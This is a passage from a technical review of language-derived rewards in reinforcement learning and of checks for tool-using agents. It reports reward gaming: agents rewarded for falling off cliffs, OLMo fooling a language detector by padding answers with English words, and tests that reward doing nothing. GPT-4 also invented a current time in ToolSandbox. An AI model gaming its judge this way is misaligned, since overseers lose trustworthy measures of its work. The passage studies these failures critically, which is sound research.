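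On held-out Crafter data, 98% of the matches the reward model reported were correct, yet agents trained with it did badly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar situations during training. The rarity of success probably contributes too. Suppose a model accepts 97% of successes and wrongly accepts 1% of failures. If half the test examples are successes, 99% of its acceptances are correct. But if a new agent fulfils the instruction at only one step in a thousand, the model accepts about ten wrong steps for every correct one, so only 9% of its acceptances are correct.

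A map of rewards in Montezuma's Revenge showed that agents earned them across large areas of the room. Agents even earned rewards for falling off cliffs. Switching to X-CLIP, a model pretrained on video, didn't help. Its precision was only 0.21 on Crafter and 0.17 on Minigrid, a grid world drawn with simple shapes.

### Three rooms and three reward rules

A trained reward model can fail for many reasons, including poor data and unfamiliar graphics, so Huang and colleagues also simulated the reward in their 2023 study. Their program compared the agent's true states and actions with target trajectories for each sentence. This avoided recognition errors and let them add one fault at a time.

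- The full-match rule gave a reward of 1 when the agent carried out a sentence completely and in its proper turn.
- The partial-match rule also gave 0.5 for a partial match, but still enforced the order of the sentences.
- The any-order rule allowed partial matches and dropped the order as well.

The tests used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, with instructions from game forums. In room A2, the agent must climb down a ladder, cross to a rope, jump over the skull, fetch the key and return to a door near the start. Room A1 has laser gates and a gem at the far left, and room B3 has ropes, a skull and a torch. All agents in the main comparison used PPO with a curiosity bonus. Huang and colleagues measured the area under the learning curve (AUC), which is roughly the share of training episodes in which the agent reached the goal, so an agent that learns early scores higher.

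| Reward added to PPO with curiosity | A1 | A2 | B3 | Mean AUC | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.550 | 100% |
| Full matches only | 0.433 | 0.571 | 0.821 | 0.608 | 100% |
| Partial matches | 0.225 | 0.165 | 0.161 | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Any order | 0.152 | failed | failed | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Trained reward model | 0.174 | failed | 0.033 | 0.069 | 16.7% |

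Rewarding partial matches cut the mean AUC by two thirds, even though a partial match earned only half as much as a full one. Huang and colleagues reprinted these results in their 2024 paper, but described the partial-match rule as a small reward for entering a circle around each target. An agent could fall off a cliff inside that circle and still collect the reward, and the agents visited such dead ends more often.

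The perfect reward's average advantage over curiosity came entirely from room A1, where it doubled the AUC. It made no difference in B3 and significantly slowed learning in A2. In A2, the curious agents had found a shortcut by jumping straight to the rope, while the other agents followed the instructions down the ladder and along a conveyor belt.

Ignoring the order of the instructions hurt performance the most. The last instruction for A2 is "Back to where you started, walk through the door on the left". The agent starts near this door, so under the any-order rule this instruction was the easiest to make progress on. The agents kept walking to the door, which they could not open without the key. Discounting makes this problem worse. If the agent can reach the door in 20 steps, but needs 300 to fetch the key and return, then with γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 is worth 0.82 at the door and 0.05 at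 the end of the full route. An agent that carried out every instruction would still have earned the most reward in total, but the agents never got that far, even with the curiosity bonus.

The text of the 2023 paper says that learning "completely failed to converge" under the any-order rule, but its table gives a success rate of 16.7%. All of those successes came from room A1, where half the runs succeeded, while none did in A2 or B3. The last instruction for A1 is to go to the gem at the far left, which is the goal itself and requires no key, so going for the last step first does little harm there.

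The trained reward model did about as badly as the any-order rule. It was also a poor classifier, since about a third of the matches its best version reported were wrong. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of how a more accurate model would do. The simulated rules are better evidence that partial credit itself can cause the damage, at least in these rooms.

### Are false positives worse than false negatives?

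A false positive is a reward for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction, and a false negative is a missing reward for behaviour that does. Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm, and support the claim with a proof and an experiment.

The proof in the 2023 paper split the learning update into a part that points towards acceptable policies and a part that false rewards misdirect. In the 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues label that analysis "deprecated" because a reviewer found it problematic. The new proof uses the framework of heuristic-guided reinforcement learning and treats the language reward as an estimate h(s) of V*(s), the return that the best policy would collect from state s.

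A false positive makes h too high. For example, the reward model might wrongly accept "take the key" when the agent doesn't have the key. If the agent had it, the goal would be 50 steps away, so with γ = 0.99 and a final reward of 1, h is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. But the agent still has to go back for the key, so the goal is actually 150 steps away and V* is only about 0.22.

The agent trains on the reward r + (1 − β)γh(s′), averaged over possible next states s′, with discount factor βγ. The weight β lies between 0 and 1. The difference between the best policy's return and the agent's then splits into two terms. One, the regret, depends on how well the agent learns the altered task. The other is a bias due to the altered reward, and it is at most (1 − β)γ(B₁ + B₂), where

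B₁ = E[Σ (βγ)ᵗ⁻¹ (V*(sₜ) − h(sₜ))] along the best policy's trajectories,

B₂ = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (h(sₜ) − Ṽ*(sₜ))] along the agent's own trajectories.

Ṽ* is the highest value possible under the altered reward. When h is too low, B₁ grows, but only through errors on the best policy's path. When h is too high, B₂ can grow, and the agent makes this worse by seeking out the states where h is too high. If h is pessimistic, meaning that h(s) never exceeds the best one-step estimate r + γh(s′), then B₂ is at most zero. Huang and colleagues conclude that the bound holds under false negatives but not under false positives.

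That conclusion is too strong, because a missed reward can also break the pessimism condition. For example, on a path from A to B to the goal, with a reward of 1 for the last move and γ = 0.9, the true values are V*(A) = 0.9 and V*(B) = 1. If h is correct at A but misses B, then h(A) = 0.9 and h(B) = 0. The one-step estimate at A is 0.9 × 0 = 0, which is less than h(A), even though h never exceeds the true value. With β = 0.5, Ṽ*(A) is 0.45, so state A adds a positive amount to B₂. The feedback loop from overrated states is still a good reason to worry about false positives, but the proof does not establish a clean difference between the two kinds of error. The proof also compares upper bounds, and a higher bound does not necessarily mean slower learning.

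The proof assumes that certain intermediate states show whether the agent has fulfilled an instruction. For an instruction such as "touch the red ball, then the blue one", the final scene may look the same whichever ball the agent touched first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be too strong and that they have no rigorous argument for rewards that depend on the past.

Their experiment used a perfect reward for Montezuma's Revenge and added one kind of error at a time. The false-negative version removed the reward from x% of the rewarding states. The false-positive version kept every correct reward and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. Agents did worse with the false positives. But the same percentage produces far more false positives than false negatives, since a map has far more locations than subgoals. With 10 subgoals and 1,000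 locations, for instance, 10% would remove one correct reward in the first version and add 100 false ones in the second.

Huang and colleagues also treat the agent with only a curiosity bonus as the extreme case of false negatives, because it receives no language reward. It still solved every room, but that result depends on the bonus. Without it, plain PPO solved none of the rooms, though it solved A2 in every run when given the full-match reward. Missed rewards therefore seem fairly harmless when something else, such as the bonus, leads the agent to the goal.

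A 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues on less detailed instructions supports the same view. They found no significant loss when they left out some intermediate steps, since the agents could fill in the gaps. When they left out all information about actions, learning took longer and varied more between runs.

Studies of language models, which also learn from automatic judges of their answers, show both outcomes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a judge rejected every answer in English, including the correct ones. This delayed training for a long time but did not make it collapse. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by adding repetitive English words. If a judge rejects every answer in a subject, however, the model has nothing to learn from there, and its performance can only level off. *TinyV* (2025) found that reducing false negatives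 in mathematics training sped up learning and improved the final results. Missed rewards can therefore be harmful, especially when they block the only route to a reward.

### Rewards that come once and count for less when frequent

Huang and colleagues (2024) tested trained reward models on longer tasks. They wrote 97 instructions for Montezuma's Revenge. In the Minigrid task, the agent had to touch at least three objects in the right order across nine rooms. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, a fixed list of instructions led towards mining a diamond. The researchers compared the PixL2R version with ELLM−, which takes in a stretch of the recent trajectory instead of a single frame.

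They also proposed a more cautious reward, BiMI (short for binary mutual information):

r = max(1[p(l | τ) ≥ q] − p(l), 0).

Here p(l | τ) is the model's similarity score for instruction l and trajectory τ. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise. The agent receives the reward once, and the pointer then moves to the next instruction. The agent can no longer complete a sentence by collecting many small rewards.

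The paper sets the threshold using examples of correct behaviour, aiming for at least 90% of them to pass. This requires a cut-off near the 10th percentile of their scores. The paper's pseudocode instead takes roughly the 90th percentile, which would reject most correct behaviour. The models accepted 95 to 98% of correct test examples, which is consistent with the lower cut-off.

The subtracted term p(l) is the share of steps on which the score for l reached the threshold during the previous round of training. If the model detects "climbing the ladder" on 40% of steps, the reward falls to 0.6, whereas a signal detected on 2% of steps gives a reward of 0.98. Subtracting p(l) makes sense when frequent detection indicates errors, since an agent seldom spends 40% of its time finishing a climb.

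The table gives the main results. The score is a kind of average of the subtask success rates, and it favours agents that can do many subtasks over agents that excel at a few. DEIR is an exploration bonus for new observations.

| Reward added to PPO | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| PixL2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
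| PixL2R, one-time reward without the discount | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| PixL2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| ELLM− with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| PixL2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| PixL2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM− with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The ordinary language rewards did not beat plain PPO in any of the three environments. In Minigrid, adding PixL2R's reward to the exploration method DEIR cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3, which is lower than plain PPO's score.

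BiMI tripled PixL2R's score in Minigrid, but mostly by undoing harm that the language reward had caused. Combining BiMI with DEIR gave scores of 56 to 58 there, about the same as DEIR alone. Adding a language reward to exploration clearly helped only in Montezuma's Revenge, where it raised the score from 0.174 to at least 0.267. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rare language rewards gave the agent fixed points to aim for, while the exploration bonus helped it find its way between them. The agents were still far from mastering the game. They trained for 8 million frames, and the game is thought to need roughly one billion.

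On Crafter, BiMI without the exploration bonus lowered PixL2R's score by 15% and ELLM−'s by 12%. The one-time reward alone had raised them by 14% and 3%, so the discount for frequent signals caused the drop. BiMI treats repetition as a sign of error, but a player has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive. No agent with instructions matched plain PPO on Crafter, probably partly because the fixed list of instructions had none for a zombie attack. The low Crafter scores are therefore weaker evidence against similarity rewards than the Minigrid scores.

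BiMI doesn't make the model better at recognising behaviour. If the model confuses the red pill with the blue one and both score above the threshold, the wrong pill earns the same reward as the right one.

### When partial progress helps

Rewarding a completed part of a task can be different from rewarding a near miss. An agent that has picked up the right key has completed part of its task, and rewarding it for that can be entirely correct. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) builds on this difference in BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key".

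ELLA uses two classifiers. One predicts whether the agent has finished a simple instruction such as "go to the red ball". The other predicts whether that instruction is relevant to the whole task, which it learns during training from the simple instructions that recur in successful attempts. The agent receives a bonus λ the first time in an episode that it finishes a relevant simple instruction.

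When the agent completes the whole task, ELLA subtracts all the bonuses, adjusted for discounting, from the last reward. Successful trajectories therefore keep exactly the return they had without bonuses. Failed trajectories keep their bonuses, because otherwise the agent would learn nothing from partial success. To stop failure from becoming more attractive than success, Mirchandani and colleagues require

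λ < γᴴr_H / n,

where H is the maximum number of steps, r_H is the reward for succeeding at the last moment, and n is the number of possible subtasks. In one task, H was 128, n was 36 and r_H was 2, so with γ = 0.99 the limit is about 0.015. A designer who knows more about the task can allow a larger bonus. With correct classifiers, the best policy stays the same wherever the agent can still complete the task.

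Agents trained with ELLA learned faster than those trained with plain PPO or LEARN on four of the six groups of tasks. In one of these groups, the agent had to find a key of the right colour before it could open a door, which an agent exploring at random seldom manages. ELLA made no difference on a set of mixed tasks that consisted mostly of going to an object. It helped only slightly with instructions that joined two tasks in a set order. There were more than a million such instructions, and the agent rarely saw the same one twice. ELLA's relevance classifier also does not record the order of subtasks, although the environment's own reward still depended on it.

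These results are consistent with the findings on false positives, because ELLA's classifier for detecting finished subtasks was 99% accurate. When the classifier was trained on 2,000 examples instead of 15,000, the agents learned just as well. They did worse when it was trained on 500, and with 100 its accuracy was only 66% and learning broke down.

Partial credit had more mixed results in Room A1 of Montezuma's Revenge, an easy task where Huang and colleagues note that agents with language rewards learned faster. Half the runs under the partial-match rule never reached the goal, yet the mean AUC was 0.225, slightly above the 0.201 for curiosity alone. If the failed runs count as zero, the successful ones averaged about 0.45, so they learned about twice as fast as runs with curiosity alone.

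The comparison with curiosity is also limited because the 2023 study measured whether agents reached the goal, and the curious agents in A2 reached it by ignoring the instruction to climb down the ladder. This shortcut is an improvement if the instruction is only a hint, but someone who tells a robot to walk around a wet floor does not want it to find a faster way across. Huang and colleagues also point out that exploration can be harmful in dangerous surroundings, where even an imperfect language reward may be the better choice.

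Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, defend similarity scores with a small change to the formula. Their potential is

Φ(s) = 0.7 × sim(image, goal text) − 0.3 × sim(image, first image),

so the agent gains by making the scene look less like it did at the start. They tested it on frames from six successful simulated robot episodes, taken at 0, 33, 66 and 100% completion. The potential rose on 13 of the 18 steps between neighbouring frames, and from start to finish in all six episodes. It rose at every step in only two. Small objects caused trouble, such as a peg that was about seven pixels long in CLIP's input.

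Adding the signal to a hand-written reward helped PPO learn faster, including on a task in which a four-legged robot walked to a target. The frame test included no failed attempts, so it could not reveal false positives. The goals described a final scene, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", and the order of steps didn't matter.

### Stricter judges in 2026

Newer vision-language models can watch a video and answer questions about it, but they still make both kinds of error. *RoboReward* (2026) examined the robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one case, the robot successfully pulled a drawer open, but the model gave it only 2 points out of 5. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a simulated robot only on a vision-language model's judgments, without adapting the model to the task. In a nut-assembly task, the model reported success too early. The rewards rose during training,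 but the robot never completed the task.

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence threshold to guard against false positives. It improves a robot's policy by generating videos of what would happen if the robot acted in certain ways. A vision-language model judges each video, and the policy learns to imitate the ones that pass. A false positive therefore teaches the robot to copy a failure, which is worse than wasting a video on a false negative.

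When the model answered only yes or no, it classified 8 of 18 failures as successes in a set of 40 trajectories that Guo and colleagues had labelled by hand. It classified 23 trajectories as successes in total, so about a third of the examples to imitate would have been failures. They therefore count a trajectory as successful only if the model assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8, and they report far fewer false positives with this threshold. After two rounds of training, the robot succeeded in 86.8% of attempts, up from 46.0%. Training only on its successful real attempts raised the success rate to 75.2%. Their ablations changed the amount of training data but not the threshold, so it is unclear how much the threshold contributed.

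A confidence threshold offers little protection when the model is confidently wrong about something unfamiliar. *Subgoals as Compass* (Choi, Jeong and Han, 2026) adds a check for this. The method divides a task into ordered subgoals and uses CLIP with a small set of example images to estimate which stage the agent has reached. It withholds the reward if an image looks too unlike the examples. On long MiniGrid tasks, agents learned better with this reward than with existing ones.

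## When is the present state not enough?

Some instructions can't be rewarded correctly without a record of earlier steps, however well the reward model recognises the current state. A three-cell world is enough to show this.

### Three cells and one instruction

Three cells lie in a row, A–S–B. The agent starts at S and must move at every step, so from A or B it can only return to S. The instruction is "go to A, then B", so the agent should go left on its first visit to S and right on its second. A rule that assigns one fixed action to each cell cannot do this, because it always sends the agent from S to the same end.

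Suppose entering A or B earns a reward of 1 each time, with γ = 0.9. Every second move enters A or B, whatever the agent does, so the return is always 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. The agent therefore earns no more by following the instructed route than by taking any other.

Rewarding A and B by different amounts does not help. Let a be the discounted reward for a trip to A and back, and b the same for B. Repeating the trip to A forever earns a/0.19, and repeating the trip to B earns b/0.19. Alternating between them, starting with A, earns (a + 0.81b)/0.3439. This is a weighted average of the other two returns, so it can never exceed the larger one. Ending the episode at B does not help either. After a trip to A, the agent is back in the same cell with the same rewards ahead, so if the first trip was worth making, a second one is too.

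One extra bit that records whether the agent has been to A solves the problem. The new reward is 1 for entering B when the bit is on, and the episode then ends.

| Behaviour | 1 for entering either end | 1 for reaching B after A |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to A | 5.26 | 0 |
| Always go to B | 5.26 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin at S | 5.26 | 0.57 |
| Go to A, then B | 5.26 | 0.81 |

The policy, like the reward, needs the bit. If an agent sees only its current cell, its best option at S is to toss a coin, which wastes trips and earns 0.57 on average.

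### Finding out what to remember

In 1996, Bacchus and colleagues worked out how to find such extra bits automatically. They attach a reward value to each formula about the past, using operators such as "once" (at some moment up to now), "previously" (one step ago) and "since". The three-cell instruction becomes "B and once A". At each step, the agent receives the rewards for all the formulas that are then true.

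Writing the formula requires choices that the English leaves open. If the reward is for "G", the agent receives it at every moment when G holds, so it gains by staying there. "G, and not previously once G" gives a reward only the first time. Suppose a robot delivers coffee (G) on request (C). "G and once C" rewards every delivery after a request, even the tenth cup for a single request, while "G, and previously (not G since C)" rewards only the first cup after a request.

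The algorithm then works backwards from each formula. "Once A" is true now if the agent is at A, or if "once A" was true one step earlier, so the state has to record whether it was true. S and B each split into two states, one for before the visit to A and one for after, while A remains a single state, so the three cells become five states. Bacchus and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for the enlarged process also gives an optimal policy for the original. They assume a finite set of states, a finite list of formulas and an agent that always knows its current state.

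The enlarged process can have many more states than the original. In their example, a reward for "Q now, and P two steps ago" turns four states into twelve. A reward for "P held n steps ago" requires a record of the last n steps, which can take 2ⁿ forms, or 1,024 for n = 10. Tracking progress through a fixed sequence of n subgoals requires only a counter with n + 1 values. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) later replaced the formulas about the past with a forward-looking logic and designed the translation for heuristic search.

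### Tasks that no Markovian reward expresses

Abel and colleagues considered three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of fixed-length trajectories. They proved that, for each definition, there is an environment and a task that no Markovian reward expresses.

The three cells fit the last definition. A trajectory of four moves allows two round trips from S. Ranking "A, then B" above "A, then A" requires b > a, but ranking it above "B, then B" requires a > b.

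A reward based only on the present state can also fail to single out a set of acceptable policies when none of them needs memory. On a grid, the task "always move in the same direction" allows four such policies. But if going up and going right are both optimal from every cell, so is any mixture of the two, so a reward that makes all four policies optimal also makes zigzagging optimal.

Abel and colleagues assume a finite environment, a fixed discount factor and deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. They prove that there are tasks no Markovian reward can express, but not that every environment has such a task. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the theorem for every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, for example, a Markovian reward can express every set of acceptable policies.

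Such tasks are not rare, however. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, Markovian rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They gave an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They also showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. This matters for instructions because people expect them to carry over from one room to the next.

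In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask which goals a Markovian reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, and let the discount factor vary from step to step. A Markovian reward can then express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth requires that adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on the added step.

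The instruction "Go to A, then B" violates the fifth axiom. Neither a trip to A nor a trip to B fulfils it alone, so the strength of preference between them is zero. If a trip to A is added before each, only A followed by B fulfils the instruction, so that history is preferred. The axiom allows the added trip only to multiply the original strength of preference, and multiplying zero cannot give a positive number.

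Without the fifth axiom, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the resulting change in the value of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues trace examples like the zigzag to the fifth axiom and note that enlarging the state can resolve them. Abel and colleagues also describe two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule out preferring one such policy to the other, because both produce identical histories.

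Extra memory does not help with every kind of instruction. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, discuss the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". This depends on what the agent could do, whereas memory only records what it has done. In a known environment, a designer can list the states from which the agent can return and penalise all the others. The list is different in another environment, so no single reward on states and actions is right for both.

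Skalse and Abate also note that whether the present state is enough depends on how much the reward must express. If a task is defined as a single deterministic policy that needs no memory, some Markovian reward always makes that policy optimal. They prefer to require that the reward rank all policies correctly, because training on a complex problem seldom finds the best one. The three-cell instruction fails even under the easier definition, because any Markovian reward has an optimal policy without memory, and the instructed route can at best tie with it.

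### When the present state is enough

An instruction containing "then" requires memory only when two histories can end in the same state but just one of them fulfils the instruction. This happens in the row of cells, where an agent at B may or may not have been to A.

For "take the key, then open the door", the present state is enough if the door opens only with the key. Every history that ends with an open door then includes taking the key first, so a reward of 1 for an open door defines success correctly. In Parac and colleagues' task, a robot must similarly unlock a drawer before opening it. They build this fact into the reward machine so that a false report of an open drawer cannot complete the task while the drawer is still locked.

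If the door was never locked, the state can still be enough when it includes what the agent is carrying, but the timing of the reward then matters. If the reward is given when the door changes from closed to open while the agent holds the key, the agent must have picked up the key before that opening. A check at the end of the episode cannot confirm this order, because the door would also be open and the key in the agent's hand if the agent had opened the door first and picked up the key afterwards.

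Both conditions can fail even if the instruction stays the same. Someone may leave the door unlocked, or the agent may find another way through it. The agent may also see less than the full state. If the camera image doesn't show the inventory, an image-based policy needs memory to keep track of the key, even though the simulator records it.

### Why hints may still need the order

Rewards can define a task, and they can also provide what Abel and colleagues call "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. Their theorems concern only the definition of the task. Even when a reward can define success without reference to the order of steps, the agent may still need hints that follow the right order.

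Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with the key four steps to the left and the locked door two steps to the right. A reward of 1 for opening the door is correct but sparse. A good potential for shaping is the negative of the number of steps still needed. At the start that number is 10, four to the key and six back to the door. A step to the left reduces it to 9 and a step to the right increases it to 11.

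A potential that ignores the order might be minus the distance to the door. It rises from −2 to −1 when the agent steps right and falls to −3 when it steps left, so the agent's first hint is wrong. The any-order rule of Huang and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it rewards steps taken out of sequence. The correct potential needs no memory here, because the state shows whether the agent has the key, but it must use that information to determine which object comes next.

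Some intermediate rewards require a record of past events even when success can be judged from the present state. If an agent gets a bonus every time it picks up a key, and it can put the key down, it can collect more reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. Potential-based shaping removes this incentive. Giving each bonus only once per episode, as ELLA does, also removes it, but requires a record of the bonuses already given.

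### Checks for agents that work in software

Language models now act as agents that call software tools to book flights, change orders and send messages. People who design tests for these agents also have to decide whether to check the final state or the events that led to it.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, examine the final state. An agent plays a customer service employee for a shop or an airline, talks to a customer simulated by another language model, and reads and writes records in a database. The reward is

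r = r_action × r_output,

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle. The return must be the only change to the database, and the messages must contain the amounts 54.04 and 41.64.

This check accepts any order of questions and look-ups, which is sensible because many conversations lead to the same result. But it also accepts some behaviour that it should reject, because the order of some steps matters. The shop's policy requires the customer to confirm before a return, but the database looks the same without the confirmation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe r = 1 as possibly necessary but not sufficient for success.

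A later version, τ²-bench, adds telecom tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) reports that the simulated customer in these tasks can also use tools. The final state alone would not show whether the agent or the customer made a given change.

AppWorld is a set of simulated everyday apps, including email, shopping and payments, which an agent operates by writing code. *ProST* (2025) reports that people wrote several assertions for each task, and the final database must satisfy all of them. The tests also check for unintended changes, according to a comparison of benchmarks in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). They can therefore enforce some prohibitions, such as "delete nothing else", if the violation still shows in the final database. They can also check the order of steps when the apps record it, for instance in the time stamps of two messages.

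Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, check events along the way. Their test scenarios specify milestones, which must happen, and minefields, which must not. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. It has four milestones:

1. The mobile service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
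3. The agent calls the tool that sends messages, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the right message, after milestone 3.

The program scores how similar each turn of the conversation is to each milestone, from 0 to 1. It then tries the possible ways of matching turns to milestones in a permitted order and keeps the highest average similarity. If the trajectory resembles a minefield at all, the final score is 0.

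The environment already enforces part of this order, because sending a message with the service off produces an error, so reaching milestone 4 implies that milestone 1 was reached. Minefields add more than this ordering does, because they can detect events that leave no trace in the final state. In another scenario, the agent must calculate a time difference but has no tool for finding the current time. GPT-4 made up a time and called the calculation tool. The calculation doesn't change the database, so a check of the final state would not detect the mistake.

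To compare the two kinds of check, suppose the water bottle return has two milestones: the customer confirms, and then the agent issues the return.

| What the agent does | Final database | Ordered milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Gets confirmation, then issues the return | 1 | 1 |
| Issues the return, then gets confirmation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gets confirmation but never issues the return | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gets confirmation, issues the return and cancels another order | 0 | 1, unless a minefield forbids it |

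The milestones detect the reversed order but give it the same score as a return that never happened. A minefield cannot easily fix this, because any similarity above zero counts as a violation. A minefield for a sequence of two events would therefore also reduce the score to 0 when only one of them occurred. The exact comparison of databases detects the cancelled order even if nobody anticipated it.

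ToolSandbox does not test for the confirmation that τ-bench misses, and Lu and colleagues list mandatory confirmation among the problems they have not yet addressed. Its milestones can also be too strict. An agent that already knew the phone number could send the right message without searching the contacts, but would lose credit for milestone 2.

### From tests to training rewards

A check that gives a number can also serve as a training reward. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) found that earlier methods for training tool-using agents generally gave a reward only at the end, or merged all signals into one number for the whole trajectory. Both approaches make it hard to tell which step deserves the credit.

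Recent training on AppWorld uses the final tests in this way. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the fraction of tests passed as the training reward, though its evaluation requires all tests to pass. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) defines the AppWorld reward as the same fraction, P/(P + F), where P is the number of checks passed and F is the number failed. This reward lets the agent learn before its first complete success, but it does not measure the order of steps.

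The fraction of tests passed can also reward doing very little. Suppose a task has five tests, two for its goals and three for unwanted changes. An agent that changes nothing and reports that it has finished passes three tests and earns 0.6. An agent that achieves one goal and makes one unwanted change also earns 0.6. The fraction is another form of partial credit, and how well it measures progress depends on the mix of tests.

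*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that rewards based only on the outcome can be enough for long tasks, and tests this on AppWorld with a 14-billion-parameter model. It also notes that longer episodes take more time to run and can break off in more ways before the final tests give a result. The agents therefore train with a moderate turn limit and are tested with a higher one. Success on AppWorld supports outcome rewards for tasks whose result is visible in the final state, but it is not evidence that an agent will ask for permission before it acts.

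Ordered milestones could supply rewards earlier in the episode, but the cut-off for success would need to be chosen carefully. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) evaluates agents on ToolSandbox and, following earlier work, counts any score above 0.55 as a success. With four milestones, an agent that fully meets three scores at least 0.75 and passes. An agent that carried out all four events but reversed one required pair would also pass, so a training reward that used this cut-off would treat a wrong order as correct.

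Both kinds of check take a lot of human work. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined the tasks with low success rates to make sure each instruction allowed only one final database. For ToolSandbox, one expert wrote the scenarios while another played the agent to test the milestones. Lu and colleagues report that writing milestones requires detailed knowledge of the tools and many revisions, and suggest that a simpler or fully automatic method could make larger tests possible.

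## Does writing the reward as code solve the problem?

People wrote the τ-bench and AppWorld checks by hand, as programs that read a database. Since 2023, language models have written similar programs to train robots. A reward program can read the exact positions of the gripper, the cube and the drawer, so it avoids many of the recognition errors of similarity scores. It can still reward steps done in the wrong order.

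### How a language model writes a reward

The language model receives the instruction and a description of the environment's variables, such as the gripper's position or the angle of a hinge. It writes a function that computes a reward from the current values of those variables. An agent trains with that function, and the model then revises the code based on the results.

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this approach, left the language model little freedom. The reward was always a weighted sum of terms written in advance, such as the distance between two named objects. One call to GPT-4 filled in a template describing the motion, and a second turned that description into code that set the targets and weights. A planner then worked out the movements in real time, so the system used no reinforcement learning. It reliably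 handled 90% of 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the model combined ready-made movements. The template helped because, without it, the model often wrote a reward for opening a drawer but left out the term for bringing the hand to the handle.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write the reward as free-form Python. The prompt describes the environment as Python classes, with attributes such as the position of a drawer's joint and functions such as one that checks whether the gripper holds an object. It can also include a worked example from another task ("few-shot") or omit it ("zero-shot"). If the code crashes, GPT-4 receives the error message and corrects the code. After training, a person can watch a video of the robot and type a comment for the next revision. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks,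 agents trained this way did about as well as agents with expert-written rewards, or better. Simulated walking and hopping robots also learned six new movements, including a back flip, with success rates of 94 to 100%.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automates the revisions. It gives GPT-4 the environment's source code without the reward function. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions at a time, and an agent trains on each. A fitness function, which a person must supply, scores the trained agents. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function and a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new ones. After five rounds, the generated rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Leaving out the record of the separate terms lowered the average score on one group of tasks by 28.6%.

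### What the program can read

In the earlier CLIP example, the reward for a latched door was 92% of the reward for an open one. A program that reads the hinge angle can assign zero reward to the latched door. Reward code can also distinguish between two similar objects, because cube A and cube B are separate variables.

A model that writes the reward as code can still use the wrong variable. Xie and colleagues checked 100 functions generated with a zero-shot prompt and 100 with a few-shot prompt, all written without error feedback. About 13% of the zero-shot functions and 10% of the few-shot ones had errors, mostly attributes that the code misused or invented. Running the code reveals most of these errors, but not when a function measures the distance to the wrong object.

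The program also needs values to compute with, all of which are available in a simulator but have to be estimated on a real robot. Yu and colleagues located objects with an image detector and depth readings, and found the table's surface with a printed marker. Xie and colleagues also used a depth camera to run two trained policies on a real arm, although they had computed the rewards only in simulation. They acknowledge that their method assumes other components handle perception.

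### Sums and gates

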